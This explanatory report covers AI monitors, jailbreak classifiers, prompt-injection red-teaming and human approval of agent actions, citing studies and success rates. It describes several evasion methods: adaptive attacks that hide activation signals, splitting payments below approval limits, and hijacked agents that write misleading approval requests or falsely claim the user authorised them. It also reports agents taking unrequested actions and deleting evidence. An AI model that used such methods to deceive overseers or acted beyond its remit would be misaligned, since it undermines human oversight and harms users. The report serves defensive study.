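Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are among the most thoroughly tested monitors. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start with a "constitution", a written list of what the model may and may not help with. For example, the model may explain high-school chemistry but not how to obtain restricted chemicals. A language model writes example prompts and answers for each rule, and software varies them by translating, rewording and applying known jailbreak techniques.

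The team uses these examples to train two classifiers. One checks the prompt, and the other scores the answer as the model writes it and stops the model if the score passes a threshold. If a new danger appears, engineers can change the rules and generate new examples.

The main aim is to prevent universal jailbreaks, methods that work on most questions in a dangerous field. Someone trying to make a chemical weapon would need many detailed answers, and without expertise they couldn't tell which ones were wrong. A method that extracts one answer is therefore much less useful to them than a universal jailbreak.

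Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a way to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,700 hours trying. To count as universal, a jailbreak had to produce answers to all ten questions with at least half as much detail as a model without safeguards would give. None of the 113 reports achieved this. One seemed to, but only because a fault in the surrounding software let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

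However, this prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a real product. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version for chemical weapons. It refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds left out of its training, compared with 14% for the model alone. It needed 23.7% more computing power and refused an extra 0.38 percentage points of ordinary conversations, or about 19 in the sample of 5,000. But the jailbreak attempts were a fixed set, which is a much easier test than people spending thousands of hours trying to break the system. In a later public challenge, people found one universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic.

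The original classifiers judged the prompt and the answer separately, so they could miss an answer that looked harmful only when read with the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor, an "exchange classifier" that evaluates both together. This improved protection but used 50% more compute, so the team added a lighter first check and sent only suspicious exchanges to the full classifier.

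In the final version, the first check is a linear probe. While a model writes, it calculates large sets of internal numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each one by a fixed weight and adds up the results, just as the classifier of 3s and 7s did with pixels. Because the model has already calculated the activations, the probe adds almost no computation. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the system then combined the two scores.

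The table compares the versions. A serious failure is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. The first row shows a later version of the original design, which is why its refusal rate is below 0.38%.

| Version | Attempts by human testers | Serious failures | Live traffic refused | Computing cost relative to first row |
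|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The final system adds only about 1% to the cost of running one of Anthropic's larger models. In a month of real traffic, it flagged one request in 2,000, and some of the flagged requests may have been genuine attacks.

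The improvement in security is less certain, because serious failures are so rare. At the first version's failure rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 failures on average, but there would still be about a 12% chance of one or none. The versions also protected different models. The results do show that a monitor that uses little compute can force attackers to work hard. However, *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that UK AISI had jailbroken every leading system it tested, although for some models the time needed had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months.

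### Why most alerts can be false

Most of the CVs the recruiter's detector flagged were harmless, because few CVs contained an attack. A detector with a much lower false-alarm rate has the same problem when attacks are rarer. Suppose a service receives a million prompts, of which 100 are attacks, and its detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless prompts. It raises 99 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so about 9% of the alerts are real.

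If $a$ is the share of prompts that are attacks, $t$ the share of attacks the detector catches and $f$ the share of harmless prompts it flags, the share of alerts that are real is

$$\frac{a\,t}{a\,t + (1-a)\,f}.$$

When attacks are rare, reducing false alarms raises the share of alerts that are real far more than catching the last few attacks does. A detector that caught all 100 attacks would still raise about 1,000 false alarms. One that flagged only 0.01% of harmless prompts would raise about 100, and half its alerts would be real. The share is also much higher where attacks are common. At the original false-alarm rate, 91% of alerts are real if one prompt in 100 is an attack, as might be the case among accounts already under suspicion.

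At five minutes per alert, a person would need about 92 hours to review the 1,100 alerts from the million prompts. A second automated check that confirmed 99% of the real alerts and only 5% of the false ones would leave staff about 148 alerts to read, two-thirds of them real.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that when Anthropic discovered the gap, it had a model examine everything the contractors had typed while the filters were off. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red teaming, which left 62 without an obvious explanation. Staff read all 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

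The search is reassuring but not conclusive. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026, a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of its suppliers, and a red-teaming job would have been enough. Their transcripts could have been among the 348 that staff didn't read. If ten of the 378 transcripts had been real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have missed all ten about 43% of the time. The search also couldn't find any misuse the model didn't flag.

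Companies sometimes deliberately accept many false alarms. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions, because the company judged that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. People asking about their own lab results were switched to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company reduced these switches by about 85% in August 2026, after writing more detailed rules and retraining the classifier. The classifier still blocks professional work in fields such as virology, where a vaccine researcher's request can look much like an attacker's.

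### When the monitor shares the model's weakness

A second check is much less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the first, which can easily happen when both use similar models. The models may have learned from much the same text and have the same gaps, so a disguised attack that gets past one often gets past the other, just as attacks built on a substitute model often work on the real target. A monitor that reads the attacker's text may also follow instructions in it.

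In the extreme case, a model monitors itself. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic does this with Claude. After each answer, the software adds a short request for a safety assessment. The assessment covers whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, whether Claude refused, and how urgently a person should look at it. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation, and the assessments should improve as the models do.

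O'Shei (2026) points out in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* that if a prompt has led the main model to treat a request as legitimate, the same model may still make that mistake when it assesses the conversation a moment later. A small separate classifier may understand less, but the attacker's argument hasn't already influenced it. O'Shei expects companies to combine self-assessment with fixed controls that no model can override.

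Anthropic reports that, at a false positive rate of 1%, Fable 5's self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the most urgent ones. These figures measure agreement between two monitors, so they leave out attacks that both missed and can't show how often monitoring fails to catch an attack. Still, self-assessment has found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

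Cunningham and colleagues measured the overlap more directly by running two classifiers, built from different Claude models, and a linear probe on about 7,000 exchanges from human red teamers. The two classifiers tended to give high scores to the same exchanges. The probe's scores were less similar to either classifier's, although it was trained on much the same examples. Combining the probe with the larger classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, and used less compute.

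So monitors trained on the same data can still make different mistakes if they examine different things, in this case the text and the model's activations. However, the experiment used old attacks, and its results look slightly better than they should because the team chose the best way to combine each pair on the same data it used for the comparison. The experiment also doesn't show that the mistakes would stay different if an attacker tried to fool both monitors at once.

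### A test of missed attacks and false alarms

Anthropic argues that a model's internal activations are much harder for an attacker to control than its answers. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, June 2026) tested this idea on other detectors that use a model's internal signals. The attacker could see everything, including the model's weights and the detector. An algorithm searched for text that would both produce a harmful answer and make the internal signals look normal.

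HiddenDetect compares the activations a prompt produces with the pattern that usually comes before a refusal, and raises an alarm if they are similar. In one attack, the attacker changed the prompt until the similarity disappeared from the layers HiddenDetect checks. The model could still give a harmful answer because the rest of the network could still process the request.

The team also tested harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about making a bomb-shaped cake. They had set each detector to flag about 5% of ordinary harmless prompts. The table shows the results for Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023. MTK is the team's own detector.

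| Detector | Standard attacks caught | Adaptive attacks caught | Dangerous-sounding harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 83% | 4% | 6% |
| GradSafe | 71% | 12% | 9% |
| SaP | 73% | 0% | 3% |
| HSF | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| MTK | 95% | 76% | 2% |

On another small model, Vicuna 7B, the first four detectors caught none of the adaptive attacks, while MTK caught 85%. SelfDefend, which asks a language model to judge each prompt, raised the most false alarms. It caught 99% of standard attacks but also flagged 55% of the harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. Adding such prompts to its training reduced this to 26%. The same change to SaP's training reduced the share of standard attacks it caught from 73% to 41%.

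MTK compares each prompt with 800 harmless and 800 malicious examples. At every layer of the model, it records how close the prompt's activations are to those of the nearest harmless examples, and it flags prompts with an unusual pattern across layers. An attacker therefore has to make the prompt look normal across the whole model. Zhang and colleagues designed both MTK and the attack on it, and someone else might find a better attack. Tramèr's theorem about images is another reason to be wary of claims that detecting attacks is much easier than resisting them.

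The study doesn't refute Anthropic's argument about its own probe, because people who attack Claude can't see its activations. It does show that a defence based on activations isn't safe from an attacker who has the weights, as anyone can with an open-weight model. The false alarm rates would also be a problem in practice. If MTK flagged 5% of a million prompts containing 100 attacks, and caught 95 of them, only about one alert in 530 would be real.

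### Finding the attack first

Companies can also look for attacks before criminals use them. OpenAI does this for its Atlas browser with an automated attacker trained by reinforcement learning, which suits long attacks because it can work even when the attacker learns only at the end whether its plan succeeded. OpenAI says the attacker led the browser's agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps, and found strategies that the company's human red teamers hadn't.

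When OpenAI finds a new type of attack, it retrains the agent and uses the record of the attack to improve its monitoring, the safety instructions in the prompt and the surrounding software. It can also copy techniques it sees outsiders using and put them through the same process. This is close to the continuous updating that NIST recommends.

The company's search for attacks can help without finding every one, but it has to find most of them before outsiders do. If the company searches ten times as fast as all attackers together, and everyone is equally likely to come across any given attack, it will be first about 91% of the time. For the other 9%, users depend on monitoring and on how quickly the company can repair the product. Users are also exposed if outsiders discover an attack that the company found first but hasn't yet fixed.

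OpenAI later reported a low attack success rate for GPT-5.6, but that was a different model, so the result doesn't show how much the repairs to Atlas helped.

Soon after Anthropic released Fable 5, researchers at Amazon reported a way to get the model to identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier, ready within about two weeks, that blocks this technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The 99% figure applies only to the known technique, not to variations designed to beat the classifier.

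Anthropic considered the reported bypass minor because weaker models could find the same flaws. It has since drafted a scale from 0 to 4 to rank jailbreaks by how urgently they need a response. The score depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. A company that receives hundreds of reports needs a ranking like this because each repair takes time and may cause more false alarms.

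### Attacks in real use

Companies have caught people misusing their models on a large scale. In late 2025, Anthropic disrupted a spying campaign in which suspected state-backed operators used its programming agent against about thirty organisations. The model carried out most of the operation by itself. Monitoring helped to end the campaign but did not prevent the attempted break-ins. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes other operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including scams, surveillance and attempts to influence public opinion. Anthropic used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards and shared information with the authorities where appropriate.

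These cases involve users who misuse a model, so they are weak evidence of how often outsiders plant instructions for other people's agents. Coker reported a limited number of known incidents, which could mean that few people are trying, that most attempts fail, or that victims don't notice. OpenAI watches for attacks across its products, but its account of the Atlas repairs gives no figure for how many it sees.

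A platform can't simply count its alerts either. If a share $q$ of all traffic sets off the detector, the share that consists of attacks is

$$a = \frac{q-f}{t-f}.$$

In the earlier example, a million prompts included 100 attacks and produced 1,099 alerts, because the detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless prompts. If it wrongly flagged 0.109% instead, the same number of alerts would mean only about nine attacks. Few operators could measure that rate so precisely on constantly changing traffic, so staff have to read a sample of the alerts to find out how many are real.

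Missed attacks are even harder to count, because they don't trigger an alert and spot checks are unlikely to find a few attacks in a large volume of traffic. Operators are more likely to learn of them from a victim's complaint or by running a better detector over old logs.

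## Can human oversight stop attacks that get past the software?

People stop some attacks that software misses, but in recent experiments they missed most of them. Much depends on what the person can see and how long they have to look, and both are very different for someone approving an agent's next action than for someone reading yesterday's logs.

### Three jobs

An approver decides whether an agent may take a particular action. For example, when the email assistant tries to send a message, the software pauses and the user clicks "allow" or "deny". The approver can prevent the harm completely, but usually sees only a line or two about the action and wants to get back to work.

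Human reviewers, often working full-time, read logs and alerts. They can compare many users' sessions and spend an hour on a difficult case, but by then a file such as a tax return may already be gone. The few alerts that matter are also mixed in with many false ones. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies add that agents' logs are long and repetitive, and that agents can work faster than people can monitor them.

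A careful user, meaning anyone who reads an AI system's output and asks whether it makes sense, can still miss an attack. A recruiter with a ranked list of candidates may have time to open every CV, but has no sign that there is a security decision to make, and the hidden text stays invisible when they open the CV.

### Do users notice a hijacked agent?

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, gave 303 people ordinary work to do with agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. Each person did three of nine tasks. In one task, they chose the best job candidate from a set of CVs, one of which contained a hidden instruction. In another, the agent leaked private information in an automatic email reply and then deleted the evidence. The participants didn't know the study was about security. Afterwards, the researchers asked them whether they had noticed anything unusual, and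 counted "unsure" as a yes.

The researchers randomly assigned each person one of three kinds of warning. Of those who got a single notice at the start, 8.6% detected the attack, compared with 20% of those who saw a reminder beside every answer and 25% of those who got an alert that interrupted them when the agent's output looked suspicious. Only 2.7% of the single-notice group and 17.2% of the alert group could explain what was wrong. The paper gives two conflicting sets of group sizes, so the differences between the warnings are uncertain, but detection was poor in every group.

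Even with the interrupting alert, which represents the software finding something suspicious, people missed the attack three-quarters of the time. An attack that gets past the software sets off no alert, so 8.6% is probably the better guide to how many such attacks users would notice.

People who had said beforehand that they often double-checked AI output were no better at catching attacks than the rest. People with technical expertise did slightly worse than other users. Some people who missed an attack trusted the agent more afterwards, because they took the warnings as a sign of a well-run product.

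### Automation bias in people who do check

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied it in 36 people who each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the supplied tests but contained a hidden bug. Participants fixed the bug in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. The bugs were planted for the study and no attacker was involved, but a person checking the output of an attacked system has much the same problem of finding a fault in work that looks finished.

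In 65 of the 71 cases, participants checked the code in some way beyond the compulsory tests, so laziness doesn't explain most of the failures. Often the check couldn't have revealed the bug. One program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them, so only a test that included a refund, or a close reading of the code, would show the problem. Some participants reran the example they had been given, or asked the agent to check its own work. In five cases, participants produced evidence of the bug but didn't recognise it. In 34 of the 43 cases where participants missed a bug, they rated their certainty at four or five out of five.

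A visible failure made people more alert, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed a hidden bug in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after a task in which the tests had failed, but in only 1 of 11 when a trouble-free task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so it is only suggestive.

### Attention and approval fatigue

People's attention falls when they monitor something for a long time, as the psychologist Norman Mackworth showed in the 1940s. He had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps, and they missed noticeably more after the first half-hour. Attacks on an agent are much rarer than those jumps, and approvers don't watch for them full time. Each approval request interrupts other work they are trying to finish.

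Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Most requests are harmless and deserve approval, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But 62% of users had at some point turned off the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

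Anthropic also ran an experiment in which a research company recruited 1,053 paid testers to do programming work and, at some point in each session, replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the command had no effect. The testers knew that they were being evaluated but not for what. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

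The company then gave the same commands to "auto mode", in which a classifier checks each action in place of the user. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89.0%. People had refused six of the 116 it allowed, or about 5%. That is less than half their refusal rate for all commands, which suggests that the commands that got past the classifier were also harder for people to recognise. Using both checks on every command would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

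This is the most direct evidence on whether human approval adds much to a good filter, but it has limits. The testers were working in someone else's test environment with nothing of their own at stake, and they saw every request. A person who saw only the few requests that a classifier flagged as doubtful might take more care.

### What Anthropic changed

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Safe actions now go ahead without asking the user. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for another way to do the job or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the software goes back to asking about each action. The classifier is designed never to approve some actions, such as sending secret data outside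 the company, so users can't approve them out of habit. To allow such an action, users have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

Anthropic's evidence that this is safer is good for obviously dangerous commands and weaker for attacks by outsiders. In an outside company's test of 72 prompt injection scenarios, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average without auto mode's check, so the test could show little about how much auto mode helps. The attackers had also designed the injections against an older model and didn't adapt them to the classifier. In a harder test, the safety company Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real programming sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it.

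Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The company gains from agents that run longer without interruption, but it still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

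### When the request looks normal

Even an approver who isn't fatigued can lack the information needed to judge a request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the request didn't explain what the action would do. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, found that most requests in real products consist of a raw command on a single line.

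An attacker can also divide a harmful action into harmless-looking pieces. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) describes a simulated attack that split a payment into amounts too small to require approval, so no one was asked to review them. The attack succeeded every time until the researchers added a limit on the total.

Oversight is hardest when the manipulated model writes the description that the approver reads. Suppose a user asks an email assistant to send a tax return to their accountant, but a stranger's email has caused the model to use the stranger's address instead. The model's approval request may still read "Send the tax return to your accountant?" The user says yes, and the software sends the file to the stranger. Reading more carefully wouldn't have helped, because everything on the screen matched what the user wanted.

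The model may also supply the reason for skipping a request for approval. In another simulated attack, the agent claimed that the user had asked it to save something to its memory. This claim was enough for the policy to allow the action without asking the user.

### Fewer requests, for actions that matter

A simple calculation shows why approval should be reserved for costly or irreversible actions. Suppose a share $p$ of requests are malicious, the approver refuses a share $h$ of those, and each one that goes ahead causes a loss $L$. Each request then saves, on average,

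$$p \times h \times L.$$

If one request in 10,000 is malicious and the approver refuses 13.6% of those, asking for approval of an action that could cost 1,000 dollars saves about one cent on average. Asking costs more than that, because fifteen seconds of attention from someone paid 40 dollars an hour costs 17 cents. If the action could cost 100,000 dollars, asking saves 1.36 dollars on average and is worthwhile. For an action that someone can easily undo, the loss $L$ is only the cost of undoing it. The calculation leaves out the effect of each needless request on $h$, which strengthens the case for asking less often.

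The experimental evidence is less clear. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. Although no outsider had attacked the assistant, seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or posting publicly that the user was away. One group decided whether to approve each action. A second group decided on only ten, because a model allowed the other eight, which were harmless. A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

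| Who decided | Average requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Average time spent on decisions and rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user, every time | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| A model, then the user | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| The user's own rules, then the user | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

Fewer requests didn't lead to better decisions. People who wrote rules chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, which postponed most decisions. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. However, 18 requests may be too few to tire anyone, and Yan recruited some of the rule-writing group separately, so people weren't assigned to groups fully at random.

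All three groups did far better than Anthropic's testers. The requests accurately described each action in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were ones the user hadn't asked for, whereas Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command among dozens of ordinary ones. The studies differ in too many ways to show which of these differences mattered most. Even in these good conditions, 30 of the 34 people who approved every action let the assistant make an unrequested call to the airport, probably because it seemed helpful.

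*Approve What, Exactly?* reached a similar conclusion by simulation. Fewer approval requests help only if the remaining ones are about the actions that matter. The simulated approvers were software and the model of fatigue was an assumption, so the result is weak evidence about real people. The paper does show that an agent needn't ask often. Designs that tied each approval to a specific effect needed an average of 0.75 requests per task to complete AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks.

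An agent can also ask less often by having people approve a whole plan. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. They clearly read plans more critically, though many of the rejections may be about the quality of the work. A plan also can't show an instruction that the agent hasn't read yet, so approving the plan protects the user only if the software then prevents the agent from departing from it.

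### Information the attacker can't change

The remedy for a misleading description is to have ordinary software write the description instead of the model. Before sending the tax return, the software could display the file's real name and the recipient's real address, and add that the user has never written to that address before. This information comes from the computer's own records, so a manipulated model can't alter it. An outsider could still choose an address that resembles the accountant's, which is why checking past messages helps.

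None of the experiments described here compared an honest display with one written by a hijacked model, so the benefit for real users is plausible but unmeasured. The closest evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who found that alerts helped most when people could easily check the output for themselves. With the interrupting alert, detection rose from 9.8% to 50% in a web search task, where people could look up the results. In the email-answering task, where checking took more work, it rose only from 9.3% to 15%.

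### Time and authority to refuse

Participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden bug and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. This shows that a useful check can take minutes, and a user who gets dozens of requests a day can't spend five minutes on each. It doesn't prove that giving people longer would help, because finding and fixing a bug itself takes time.

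People also need to be able to stop an agent without proving that something is wrong. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants watched an agent use websites designed to manipulate visitors, for example by hiding terms that a customer would want to read. These tricks succeeded less often under supervision in 14 of 16 tasks, mainly because people ended the task when the agent did something they didn't expect. But stopping early leaves the work undone. Eight participants also said they had to keep switching between the agent's written plan and its actions on the screen, and often missed actions as a result.

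Experienced users seem to move towards this kind of supervision on their own. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites data showing that experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically more often than beginners, but also interrupt the agent more often. None of these studies compared people who had the authority to refuse with people who didn't. That comparison matters most in workplaces, where an employee who stops a payment may have to explain the delay to a manager.

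### Practice with planted attacks

Someone who rarely sees an attack gets little practice at recognising one. If an employee handles 50 requests a day and one in 10,000 is malicious, they will see a malicious request about once every 200 working days. Some airports insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage to keep screeners alert to a similarly rare threat. A company could do the same with false requests, as Anthropic did in its experiment, by changing only the text on the screen. One planted request a day would give the employee about 200 chances to practise for each real attack, and would let the company measure how many planted requests the employee catches.

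Some evidence suggests that feedback helps. After the first three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants which of their solutions had failed. The share of hidden bugs they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. Their checks were better targeted, though no more frequent. Part of the improvement may have come from getting used to the tasks or realising that the study contained traps. Nobody tested whether the improvement lasted.

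The evidence is weaker for hijacked agents. More than 90% of the people who noticed an attack after a reminder or an alert told Li and colleagues that they would be more cautious in future. But these people had already done well and were only stating an intention, and self-reported caution had no relation to success in the study.

### What official advice and the law require

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend human approval for actions that have a high impact or are hard to reverse, such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting important records. The people who design or operate the system, not the agent, should decide which actions these are. Otherwise, a manipulated model could generate a reason to skip approval. Requests to delete logs should also need human approval. For the riskiest actions, the agencies recommend requiring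 agreement from several agents as well as a person. They also advise organisations to test regularly whether an agent can bypass its human checks.

In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that the people responsible must be able to understand what the system can and can't do. The official text in the European Commission's *Article 14* adds that they must be able to interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to give these people the necessary training and authority.

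These duties do not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus postponed them, along with those in Article 15. For software that screens job applicants, they start on 2 December 2027, according to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

Article 14 also requires that overseers be able "to remain aware" of their own possible automation bias. The experiments give little reason to think awareness helps much. Li and colleagues' participants rated a medical task as the most dangerous of the nine, yet noticed only 7.3% of the attacks in it. A recruiter who knows about automation bias still can't see white text on a white page. The duty to make a system's output easy to interpret and reverse looks more useful, because it changes the information and controls the overseer has.

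### Who is responsible for a missed attack?

Critics say that relying on vigilance moves responsibility from the developer, who could make the product safer, to a user who can't. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone" because they take the blame for a failure they had little control over, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. Dissanayake and colleagues similarly argue that a user can be formally responsible for an agent's work without understanding it well enough to judge it. Anthropic now concedes part of this criticism, having cited the burden on users as a reason for replacing its own requests. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports a warning that too many people treat human oversight as "a panacea" and stop worrying once somebody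 is overseeing the system.

Some decisions do belong to the user. A developer can't know whether a company really has a new supplier, or whether an employee meant to delete last year's photographs. The organisation also chose to connect the agent to its bank account. Removing people from such decisions would mean relying on the developer's classifier to predict what they wanted. Article 14 also obliges the provider to build a system that people can effectively oversee, so the law doesn't put all the responsibility on the user.

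It is fair to hold users partly responsible for approving a harmful request if it showed them what a careful person needs to make the right choice, such as an unfamiliar address next to the words "tax return". It is much less fair when the request is a line of code that few users could interpret, or a description written by the hijacked model. The user still bears the loss when a classifier lets a dangerous command through, so automatic checks don't settle who is responsible. But a developer can measure how often its classifier fails and improve it for everyone, while each user can only try to pay more attention.

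## How much protection do design, monitoring and people give together?

Suppose the email assistant has three protections. Its developer has trained the model to ignore instructions in emails, a filter checks each email before the model reads it, and the user approves every outgoing message. Each protection misses 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, the share of attacks that get past all three is

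$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001,$$

or 0.1%. This is the appeal of defence in depth, because three mediocre protections can do as well together as one excellent one.

In practice, their failures overlap. An email that reads like an ordinary office notice may fool the model, the filter and the user for the same reason. If an attack that gets past one protection has a 50% chance of getting past each later one, the share that gets through is

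$$0.1 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.025,$$

or 2.5%, which is 25 times as high. A fourth protection of the same kind would cut the first figure by nine-tenths but the second only by half. So the owner should look for a protection that fails in different circumstances. A software check on the recipient's address is a good candidate, because it doesn't depend on how the attacker words the email.

Extra protections also block more harmless messages. If each of the three wrongly blocks 1% of them, and the mistakes are independent, together they block about 3%.

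### When the attacker keeps trying

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

This formula gave the earlier figure of 63% for 100 attempts with a 1% chance each. For 100 attempts on the email assistant, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% if the three protections fail independently and 92% if their failures overlap as described.

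Real attempts aren't independent either, but here the overlap helps the defender. In the tests of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned earlier, also covered in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the success rate rose from 4.7% with one attempt to 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have reached 38% with ten and 99% with 100.

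A likely reason is that some situations are much easier to attack than others. Suppose half the situations were immune to this attacker and each attempt in the other half had a 9.4% chance of succeeding. The attacker would succeed 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 31% with ten and 50% with 100, which is closer to the real results. More attempts of the same kind would fail in the immune half, but a better attacker might succeed there.

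An owner therefore can't judge from a developer's single-attempt figure how well the product will withstand repeated attacks. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, while it operated a computer through the screen, succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and no extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without the extra safeguards and 57.1% with them.

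### Why limiting the damage matters as much

The average loss from attacks depends on their number $N$, the share $p$ that succeed and the loss $L$ from each success:

$$\text{average loss} = N \times p \times L.$$

Suppose a company receives 1,000 malicious emails a year, 2.5% of them succeed, and each success costs 10,000 dollars. The company loses 250,000 dollars a year on average. It could reduce this to 10,000 dollars by blocking more attacks, so that only 0.1% succeed. It could achieve the same reduction with its existing filters by limiting each loss to 400 dollars, perhaps by restricting what its AI assistant can open and send.

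Blocking attacks and limiting their damage look equally good until attackers improve. If a new technique succeeds half the time, the company that relied on blocking loses $5 million a year, while the one that limited the damage loses $200,000. A limit on payments or file access works however the attacker words the email, provided the software enforces it correctly.

An average success rate also doesn't show whether losses are spread out or happen all at once. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that summarises it. A 2.5% success rate might mean that each email compromises 25 of these agents, or that one email in 40 compromises all of them. A company could recover from 25 small thefts more easily than from a thousand at once.

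Some attacks cause losses that have no natural limit. Nobody can recall a private document after a criminal has copied it, and no refund can make up for helping someone build a biological weapon. In these cases, the owner has to make a successful attack extremely unlikely or avoid giving the system the relevant access or ability.

### Anthropic's tests with and without safeguards

Anthropic publishes unusually detailed figures on how much protection its safeguards add. Its September tests of Fable 5.1 include coding tasks in which Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan, planted instructions in material the agent would read. Shade combines automated search, reinforcement learning and ideas from human attackers. Gray Swan trained it against earlier Claude models on the same 40 scenarios used in the test, then gave it 200 attempts at each scenario.

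The extra safeguard was a set of prompt injection probes, which inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. The table gives results for the stronger of two versions of Shade. All the models could reason before answering.

| Model | Successful attempts, no probes | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios broken, no probes | Scenarios broken, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
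| Fable 5 | 86.87% | 34.09% | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% | 36 of 40 | 35 of 40 |

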